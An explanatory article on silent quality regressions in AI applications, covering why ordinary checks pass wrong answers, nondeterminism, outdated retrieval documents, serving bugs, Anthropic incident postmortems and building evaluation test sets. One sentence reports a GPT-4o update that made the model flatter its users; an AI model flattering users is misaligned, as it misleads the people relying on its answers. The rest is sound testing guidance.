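# Silent quality regressions in AI applications: how wrong answers pass health checks, and how to catch them

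## What a silent quality regression is and why ordinary checks pass it

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. A silent quality regression makes an AI application's answers worse without causing an error, crash or alarm. An AI application, such as a customer-service assistant or coding tool, answers questions or carries out tasks using a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. The application also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that go to the model with every request), a serving stack (the hardware and software that run the model) and often a retrieval step that looks up documents for the model to answer from.

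Most regressions cause visible errors, such as a page that fails to load or a log full of exceptions. When an AI application's answers get worse, it still displays fluent text in the right place on the screen. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a risk called "instability under change", in which a system passes its tests and later degrades although nobody has changed the host application's code. The cause may be a new version of the model from the supplier or an update to the documents the system uses.

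### Answers that became wrong and answers that always were

Suppose an online shop's assistant answers 20,000 questions a day, 90% of them correctly. The shop recently cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 and published a new policy page, but left the old one up. The assistant looks up answers in an index, a searchable copy of the help pages, and while the index held both pages, the new one ranked first. Then a nightly rebuild of the index drops the new page, perhaps because the import script can't handle its layout. From that night, a search for the refund window returns the old page, and the assistant tells every customer who asks that they have 30 days.

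About 667 questions a day, or one in thirty, concern the refund window. The assistant used to get 600 of them right and now gets none. Overall, correct answers fall from 18,000 a day to 17,400, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If a customer relies on the wrong answer and returns a pair of shoes on day 20, the shop refuses the refund.

The assistant was already giving 2,000 wrong answers a day before the rebuild, so only the 600 new errors are a regression. The team can look for the change that caused them and undo it. The older errors are defects too, but the shop has never had a better version to return to, so fixing them means building one.

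A single accuracy figure mixes the two groups. To separate them, the team has to ask the application the same questions before and after a change and look for negative flips, which are questions it answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. If the same rebuild had also repaired 600 answers about delivery times, accuracy would have stayed at 90% while every customer who asked about refunds got a false date. Accuracy can also fall without a regression, for example when customers start asking harder questions in the weeks before Christmas.

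### What each check asserts

The shop's engineers run the usual checks, and every check still passes on the morning after the rebuild.

Compilation and type checking check that the code is well formed and that each function receives the kind of value it expects. A system prompt is a string, so the compiler accepts any text in its place, including a disastrous instruction. The compiler doesn't check the help pages either, because they aren't in the code.

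A unit test runs one component in isolation on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends such tests for the deterministic parts of an agent (an application in which the model chooses actions, such as searches or commands, as well as words). Calling the real model every time would be slow and its replies would vary, so developers usually replace it with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. They also mock other outside services. In a typical example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the test replaces a web search service with a mock that returns one result, titled "Test". It then checks that "Test" appears in the search tool's output and that the tool called the service exactly once, with the right query and a request for five results. Companion tests check that an empty query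 raises an error and that a broken connection produces an error message.

These tests are good at checking that the code passes data correctly between components. But in the shop's test, the fake search always returns the 14-day policy page because a developer hard-coded it, so the test passes whether or not the real index contains that page.

Tests of the code around the model are often incomplete, too. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used open-source agents whose tests all rely heavily on mocks. They traced which lines of code depend on the model's output and found that existing tests ran only 44% of those lines on average. They also planted small artificial faults in that code and counted how many made a test fail. About a third did, ranging from 4% in the worst project to 71% in the best. Roughly 38% of the faults were in code that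 no test ran, and another 26% were in code that ran without making any test fail. Better tests would close that gap, and the same study offers a tool for writing them. But they would not help the shop, whose code for handling the model's replies is correct and has not changed.

Integration tests run the real components together. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as checks on the whole path from the user's input through retrieval to the model. They often check the reply quite loosely because its wording varies. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints a test in which a live agent has to make two calls to an outside service at once. The test passes if the reply does not contain the word "error". The shop's integration test sends a question about refunds, gets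 a document from the index and a paragraph from the model, and passes.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* includes a test that comes closer to catching this fault. The test adds data to the knowledge base, then confirms that a query returns it. It would catch an index that had stopped accepting new pages altogether, but it would miss this fault because it supplies its own page and the script fails on a different one.

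Format validation checks that a reply parses, contains the required fields, and lists at least one source, and that the source links work. An answer that cites the old policy page passes the link check because the page still exists. The answer also agrees with that page.

The remaining checks run while customers are using the service. A health check sends a request every minute or so and checks only that a response comes back in time with status code 200, the web's code for success. The error rate is the share of requests that end in a failure code or an exception, and a false sentence raises no exception because no code checks whether it is true. Latency is the time a reply takes, and the old page takes no longer to find than the new one. Cost depends mainly on the number of tokens, the fragments of text that model suppliers bill for, and "30 days" uses no more tokens than "14 days".

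Barking Iguana's *Catching a Regression After the Deploy, Not From the Complaints*, a practice exercise for developers, tells a similar invented story about a freight company. One answer in six became vague on a Wednesday morning, but nobody raised it until a support team lead opened a ticket on the Friday. The monitoring could not distinguish the vague answers from good ones because they had the same success code, arrived in the usual time and were about the usual length. Latency was therefore flat, there were no server errors, and spending on tokens was within four percent of the previous week's.

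Some quality regressions do move these numbers. A prompt edit that makes answers ramble raises cost, and a tool that fails and retries raises latency. An alarm can catch these regressions, but only by chance, and it will catch fewer of them if the team tunes its thresholds to avoid false alarms.

Applications that chain several agents together have more places where this kind of fault can occur. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a cascade in which a bad prompt change in an early agent degrades the later ones without producing any errors. Unless the team evaluates each agent separately, the fault appears only as a drop in quality at the end of the chain.

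### The oracle problem

A check could, in principle, test whether an answer is true, but finding a reliable way to do that was a problem in software testing long before language models. Testers call any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on the problem and related topics.

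For much ordinary code, it is easy to check whether an output is right. If a function adds up a shopping basket, the developer works out the correct total once and writes it into the test. But no formula gives the right answer to a customer who asks, "I bought these boots three weeks ago, can I still send them back?" The answer depends on the policy in force, and perhaps on the delivery date or whether the boots were in a sale. A person who knows the policy can judge the reply, but at one minute each, reading a day's 20,000 replies would take about 333 hours, a full working day for more than forty people.

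Barr and colleagues give definitions that show where the ordinary checks fall short. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and let D be the oracle a team actually has. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is in fact correct:

D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct:

G(a) ⇒ D(a)

In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete. The shop's health check, treated as an oracle for answers, is complete because it accepts all 17,400 correct answers, but it is far from sound because it also accepts all 2,600 wrong ones. Barr and colleagues call checks like this implicit oracles. They need no knowledge of what the program is for and catch only "obvious" faults such as crashes.

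Exact comparison with a stored answer has the opposite problem. It accepts only a sentence known to be true, but it rejects almost every correct answer the assistant gives. If the stored answer is "You can return items within 14 days", then "Returns are open for two weeks" and "Sorry, your 14 days ended last Tuesday" both fail, even though both are correct. Barking Iguana predicts that a team will mute such a check within a week, which seems about right.

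A looser test that only checks for "14 days" somewhere in the reply still rejects the correct answer "two weeks", and it now accepts the false answer "The 14 days apply only to sale items, so you have 30". The test also depends on the stored answer staying correct. If the shop had recorded its reference answers before it changed the policy, the test would look for "30 days", pass the false reply and fail the correct one.

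A previous version of the system can also serve as an oracle, which Barr and colleagues call a derived oracle. This suits regressions because comparing the two versions finds changed answers without anyone needing to know the right ones in advance. It works well when outputs are numbers. With free text, nearly every answer differs a little from the previous version's, so a difference in wording isn't evidence of a fault. When the substance differs, someone still has to decide which version is right, because the new answer may be correct, as it was on the day the shop cut its refund window.

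So a check on whether an answer is true has to compare its meaning with a source of correct answers that somebody keeps up to date. Comparing meaning and maintaining the source both cost money, unlike the checks that come free with a hosting service.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Exact comparison would be a little less hopeless if the assistant at least repeated itself. Usually it does not, for two separate reasons.

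One is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose only two candidates matter, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds of nine to one become eighty-one to one, and the likelier token comes up almost 99% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top candidate, so the randomness ought to vanish.

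In practice it does not vanish, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can alter the result. In the article's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions inside the model. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then read differently.

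Researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but a test that compares strings would treat them as different answers.

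Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the old calculations took 55 with the new ones, and 42 after some tuning. Only whoever runs the server can change these calculations, so a shop that rents access to a model can't.

Perfectly repeatable output wouldn't solve the shop's problem either, because the assistant would give the same false refund period every time a customer asked the same question. A team that has repeatability should use it, since it makes changes easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether an answer is right.

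### What open-source projects test

Because the usual checks cannot catch silent quality regressions, it matters how many developers have added other checks. Companies rarely publish their tests, so the best evidence comes from open-source code.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. They read documentation, source code, configuration and tests, and recorded four things about each project: where the agent can act, what restrains it, what the tests cover and which risky situations could arise. For tests, they found:

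| Kind of test in the repository | Projects (of 157) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks, adversarial or similar tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or similar attack tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The conventional tests cover things such as parsers, storage and the clean-up of temporary workspaces. The study mainly examines security, specifically whether an agent's actions stay within authorised limits when it can run commands, read files or use a signed-in browser. It therefore provides limited evidence about answer quality. The group of 78 combines benchmarks of task performance with simulated attacks, so half is closer to an upper limit on the share of projects that test answer quality. The count is also based on what each repository contains, so a forgotten evaluation script counts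 as much as one that runs every night, while a serious test set that a team may keep private is not counted.

Hasan and colleagues collected about 16,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and about 111,000 from 439 applications built on such frameworks, then classified samples of 377 and 382 by hand. Tests of tools and similar supporting parts made up 29.7% of the framework sample and 39.2% of the application sample. Tests of the model made up about 5% of each sample. Tests of prompts made up only around 1%, although a prompt is among the easiest parts of an application to change and a small rewording can alter the application's behaviour. According to figures the study cites, tests of the model take up 24–30% of the effort in older kinds of machine-learning software.

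Tests that judge the meaning of an answer were about as rare as tests of prompts. The study tracked one tool for writing them, DeepEval, which can have a second language model grade the reply. It appeared in none of the framework tests and in 1.1% of the application tests. One example checks whether a reply about a job application names the right company and no other. A similar test could have caught the shop's error if it had included the right question and an up-to-date answer to compare against. By comparison, mocks and other stand-ins appeared in 20–24% of tests.

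Percentages this small rest on a handful of functions, roughly four in each sample for prompts, so the exact figure means little. Ten repositories also supplied about 70% of the application tests, and the sampling kept that proportion. The search covered only Python files with names beginning "test_", so it would have missed an evaluation suite in a differently named script or a spreadsheet. The true share of teams that check their prompts is probably higher than 1% suggests, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

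Hasan and colleagues explain this partly by habit. Developers prefer to test what they can control and observe, and automated pipelines depend on the same input giving the same output. Some open-source teams have responded to randomly failing tests by replacing the model with a mock, which makes the results consistent but means the tests no longer run the model.

The study's other explanation is cost. It cites a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 answers graded by a top reasoning model. At that rate, the shop would pay about $1,580 a day to grade every answer it gives. That is a fair reason not to grade them all, but grading the answers to a fixed set of 300 questions before each release would cost about $24.

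## Listing the changes that can make answers worse

The shop's engineers would not find the cause of the wrong refund answers in their code history, because nobody had changed the code. A team can trace a fault only to a change it knows about. So before writing tests, it needs to list everything that can alter an answer, who can change each item, and where those changes are recorded.

When a customer asks about a pair of boots, the application sends the model the question along with the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of the tools the model may use and the passages that retrieval found. It also specifies the model and settings such as temperature, and the serving stack turns all of this into a reply. If the team keeps its prompt and settings in files alongside the code, version control records each edit to them. It won't record a rebuilt retrieval index,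 a prompt edited in a web dashboard or a new configuration on the supplier's servers.

### The model, its settings and its tools

A new model can change every answer at once, but a team that switches deliberately knows when the change happened. Changes are harder to track when an application chooses between models by itself. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained on Reddit that it handed tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. One commenter noted that a person at the screen can correct a poor result, while in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed for several more tasks. These are impressions rather than measurements, but recording the model's name with every reply would show how often the smaller model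 was used. Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

Settings can get lost between the configuration file and the model. Engineers at Coveo, a company that sells search software, suspected this when a model called Nova Lite behaved oddly at temperature 0. They asked it for a random number 100 times while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At 0, the answers varied about as much as they should have at 0.6 or 0.7. When the engineers tried 0.0000000001 instead, the variation fell. The cause was a common programming mistake. Some languages treat the number 0 as "false", so the library that passed on the settings acted as if nobody had set a temperature. The requests succeeded, and the temperature was still set to 0 in the engineers' own code. A team that logs each request as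 it leaves the application, and not just the intended settings, would see the missing value.

Tools can change an answer even when every call to them succeeds. Suppose the shop's assistant gets delivery dates from a courier, and the courier switches from day-first to month-first dates. A parcel that arrived on 3 April now appears as "04/03", so the assistant reads the date as 4 March and rejects a return that is still within the deadline. Comparing each day's tool replies with a stored sample would expose the new format. Changes to the tools' descriptions belong on the list too. The model reads these descriptions when it decides which tool to call, so rewording one is in effect an edit to the prompt.

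### Claude Code, March to April 2026

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the application, involving reasoning effort, conversation history and the system prompt. The model and the API (the interface through which other software calls it) were unaffected.

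On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision.

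In this case, Anthropic's tests did find a drop, but Anthropic decided that the extra speed was worth it. So InfoQ wasn't quite right that the evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. A better test would not have prevented the mistake, but asking a sample of users which setting they preferred might have.

The second problem was a caching bug. Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history and sends it back with every later request, so that the reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic's servers cache recent input to make the next request cheaper and faster, but they discard the cache after a period without activity. When a user comes back after an hour, the servers therefore have to process the whole history again. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a single message with a history of 900,000 tokens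 would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour. The application was supposed to remove the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Instead it removed the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that started a new turn, so the current reasoning was dropped too. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

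The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and dogfooding, in which staff use the product for their own work. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and few tests wait that long. Two unrelated pieces of work also hid the bug from staff: an internal experiment with message queues and a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

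The bug probably did raise one ordinary measurement, the number of cache misses, because requests without the old reasoning no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A chart of cache misses, with resumed sessions plotted separately, might have exposed the bug before any test of answers did. To test the answers themselves, a team has to simulate the idle hour and then ask something that depends on an early turn. In the shop's case, a test customer could mention that the boots came from a sale, leave for an hour and then ask whether the boots can be returned.

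Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7, the company's newest model at the time, found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single trial on a known bug, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

The third change was to the system prompt. On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the prompt (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. When many evaluations are run, one can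 drop by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a similar drop on two models. The risk of a strict word limit was also foreseeable, because Anthropic had said that the model is better at hard problems partly because it writes more.

It is unclear how much worse Claude Code became overall. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, put the fall in code quality at 47%. His team tracked defects, security issues and task completion, so that figure isn't comparable with a 3% drop from one line of a prompt. Another user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Counting tool calls doesn't require judging whether answers are right, so a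 team with similar logs could do it every day.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems or tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Nolan writes that Anthropic implied in its early replies that users were largely to blame, and that many users suspected the company of rationing computing power. The company says it never degrades its models on purpose.

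Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to improve its code reviewer. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, continue the line-by-line ablations, and restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else will go through a trial period and a gradual release.

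### Missing and outdated documents

An application that uses retrieval also takes documents as input, and these change whenever somebody edits a page. The application splits each document into passages, called chunks, and stores them in an index. The search ranks the chunks by how well they match the question, and the application sends the top few to the model.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) explains that splitting pages into chunks can itself cause errors. In an example about natural disasters, the search found a chunk that named the Philippines but missed another about typhoons that form in the Pacific, because that chunk said only "the country" and lacked the keyword. Chunks that are too large mix several topics, which pushes the right chunk down the ranking and gives the model unrelated material to answer from when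 it should say that it doesn't know. A new version of the splitting script can therefore make answers worse even if every page is still in place.

*An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) gives small firms a list of questions for finding such faults. A person has to check whether the tool can read tables and images, and whether the splitting has cut an excerpt in two. A program can measure context recall (whether the search found all the relevant chunks) and context precision (whether the chunks it found are all relevant), but only if somebody has already recorded which chunks each question needs. For the shop's refund question, that record would be one line naming the new policy page. A nightly check against it would have shown recall on refund questions falling from 100% to zero after the rebuild, without anyone reading an answer.

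Losing the new page did more harm because the old one was still there. With neither page, the assistant might have said it didn't know. Searches can't easily exclude outdated pages because they cover the same subject as current ones in much the same words. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, found that the systems it tested retrieved outdated documents in more than half of cases, and that these documents damaged the answers far more than passages that were merely distracting.

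Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document overturns an answer that the model gets right without it. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the official position had reversed. Given an outdated document with no instruction about how to use it, a Llama model gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and a Qwen model to 37%. When the models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Greater knowledge gave little protection. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but it got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document with each question.

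The test documents were very short, little more than a year and a recommendation, so a full page with a visible revision history might do less damage. In other ways, the shop is at greater risk. A model is unlikely to have learned one shop's refund policy in training, so it has nothing to check the old page against. Teams often tell a model to answer only from the retrieved pages so that it doesn't invent policies, which makes an outdated page more dangerous. But the same tendency to follow documents also makes retrieval useful. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied up-to-date documents, the models followed them in 97–100% of trials.

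Putting a date on each page does little on its own to prevent outdated answers. Researchers tested 50 cases in which the question and document stayed the same and only the date on which the model had to answer changed. The document was valid on one date and out of date on the other, but the answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model did so in 47 cases when the notice was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

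The researchers also tried ranking newer documents higher, which cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. Ranking by date would not have helped the shop, because it can't promote a page that isn't in the index. A note on the old page saying when the 30-day policy ended might have helped, since the assistant could then have passed the question to a person, but deleting the page would have been simpler.

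### The serving stack

The serving stack can change the answer even when the model, prompt and documents stay the same. Some of this variation comes from the rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced to batch size, which can make a model that reasons at length follow a completely different line of reasoning. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when only the system configuration changed, such as the batch size or the number and type of graphics processors (GPUs). A supplier that moves to new chips could therefore shift an application's scores without introducing a bug.

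Serving software also has many real bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five widely used programs for running language models and found that over 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of two such programs, vLLM and SGLang. Among the 70 that developers had resolved, the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on benchmarks.

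In one of these cases, a fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% with no error or warning. In one example, the model had to add up a food order with a delivery fee and a tip, and the correct total was $29. Under vLLM, it got the price of each item right but then added the wrong numbers and answered $100. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, a mistake in how vLLM limited the earlier text that parts of the model could use.

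For about half of the resolved faults, developers found the cause partly by running the same model in other software and comparing the results. Gu and colleagues automated this method with a tool that compares the calculations inside the model step by step with those of a trusted version. On a benchmark of known faults, the tool identified the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases, at about $30 each. It also found four new faults that developers confirmed. A team that runs its own model can use this kind of comparison, but the shop rents its model, so it can compare only the final answers.

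### Anthropic's servers, August to September 2025

An application that uses a rented model depends on the supplier's checks, which can miss a fault for weeks. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults on the company's servers that made some answers worse in August and early September 2025.

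On 5 August, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens, a feature Anthropic had not yet released. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. The fault affected a far smaller share of Sonnet 4 requests on other companies' clouds, at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on all platforms on 18 September.

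About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The actual routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

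On 25 August a faulty configuration on the TPU servers began giving high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. A reply to an English question might include a Thai greeting, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test is easy to automate because a program can detect Thai script in an English answer without checking whether the answer is right.

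The remaining fault was in the step that picks each token. Before drawing a token at random, Anthropic's software ranks the tokens from most to least probable and keeps those at the top until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This is called "top-p sampling", and it excludes unlikely tokens that might produce nonsense. The ranking is complicated because a large model runs on dozens of chips, and the software has to combine their results.

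In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Two steps could then disagree about which token had the highest probability. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.712, which becomes about 0.711 in the 16-bit format. If one step sets the cutoff at 0.712 and the next compares the rounded value with it, the software drops that token.

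Anthropic added a workaround that December. In late August 2025 it released a rewrite of the sampling code to fix the precision problem, and removed the workaround because it believed the rewrite had dealt with the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the "approximate top-k" operation, which the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation tolerates small errors among the least probable tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

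In the earlier example, two candidate tokens had probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the software loses the first, it has to choose the second. If those tokens were "14" and "30", the shop's assistant would give the wrong refund period even with the correct policy page in its input.

This fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports matched the fault. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault in that model. It then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and ran more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, accepting a slight loss of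 efficiency.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting. One reason, according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model can produce one wrong token in a long solution, correct the error a line later, and still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the final result. Detection was also harder because the fault affected few requests. Had Anthropic sent 300 test questions through the faulty routing in early August, two or three would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all of those answers had been wrong, the score would have dropped by no more than one percentage point.

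Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from seeing the bad conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. To protect users, the rules limit how and when staff can see what users write, especially if the users have not submitted it as feedback.

That left Anthropic relying on users' complaints, which led it to the faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. But the symptoms differed between platforms and looked like random variation, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), still listed only two faults. A dated list of every change, including routine ones, would have let the engineers check what had changed when complaints jumped.

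Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its live servers, where a routing fault would show. It also planned tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of proper unit tests and objected that the company was just relying more on evaluations. A unit test comparing the approximate operation with an exact one would be easy to write, but the fault depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, so the test would have to run on TPUs with many combinations of the two to have a good chance of finding it.

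### Changes, symptoms and checks

Many of the checks below don't require anyone to judge whether an answer is right, so a team can run them often and cheaply.

| Change | Symptom | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The application hands work to a smaller model | Weaker results on some tasks | Log the model's name with every reply |
| A library drops a setting, such as temperature 0 | Answers vary more than expected | Log requests as sent; repeat one question many times |
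| Lower reasoning effort | Faster but poorer work on hard tasks | Compare both settings on hard tasks; ask users which they prefer |
| A new instruction in the system prompt | A small drop on some kinds of task | Run broad evaluations on each model, with and without the instruction |
| The application removes conversation history | Forgetting, repetition, odd tool choices | Test long and resumed conversations; chart cache misses |
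| A tool returns data in a new format | Wrong dates or amounts, with no failed calls | Compare each day's tool replies with a stored sample |
| The index loses a page | Answers from an older page, or none | Check that known questions retrieve the right page |
| An outdated page stays in the index | Confident answers that used to be true | Search for replaced pages; delete them or state when they ceased to apply |
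| A new way of splitting documents | Answers that leave out part of a rule | Measure context recall before and after |
| Requests go to wrongly configured servers | Some users get bad answers, others notice nothing | Run evaluations continuously on live servers |
| A fault corrupts token probabilities | Stray foreign characters, broken code | Scan replies for unexpected scripts and syntax errors |
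| A fault drops the most probable token | Occasional wrong words that are hard to reproduce | Compare with an exact method on the same chips, at many batch sizes |

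## Building a test set that contains the failures that matter

Logging which model replied or which pages a search returned can show that something changed. To find out whether the answers got worse, a team needs a test set, a fixed collection of questions with a note of what counts as a right answer to each. The team runs the set before and after each change. The choice of questions limits which failures the team can find, so a set with no question about the refund window would have scored the same before and after the shop's rebuild.

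### Reading conversations and writing down what is wrong

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe the first steps. The team gathers full records of real conversations, and someone who knows the customers reads them and notes in plain words whatever went wrong. The team then groups the notes into named failures. In the shop, "quoted last year's postage" and "offered a discount that ended in March" might both go under "outdated policy". Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to list the qualities of a good answer before looking at any data, since only the logs show which errors occur.

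*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends that developers start with 100 varied conversations and annotate at least the first 30 themselves. A team with very little time could follow *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (hamel.dev, 2025) and spend half an hour reading 20–50 answers after each significant change.

These are rules of thumb, and they can miss rare failures. If the shop picks conversations at random, 100 of them have a 97% chance of including a question about the refund window, but 20 have about a 49% chance. A failure that affects one conversation in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. The reader also has to know the current policy, because a polite reply promising 30 days looks correct.

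Next, the team writes a rule for each failure. For the refund window, the rule might be that the reply must state the 14-day limit, in any wording, and must not promise a refund to a customer who is past it.

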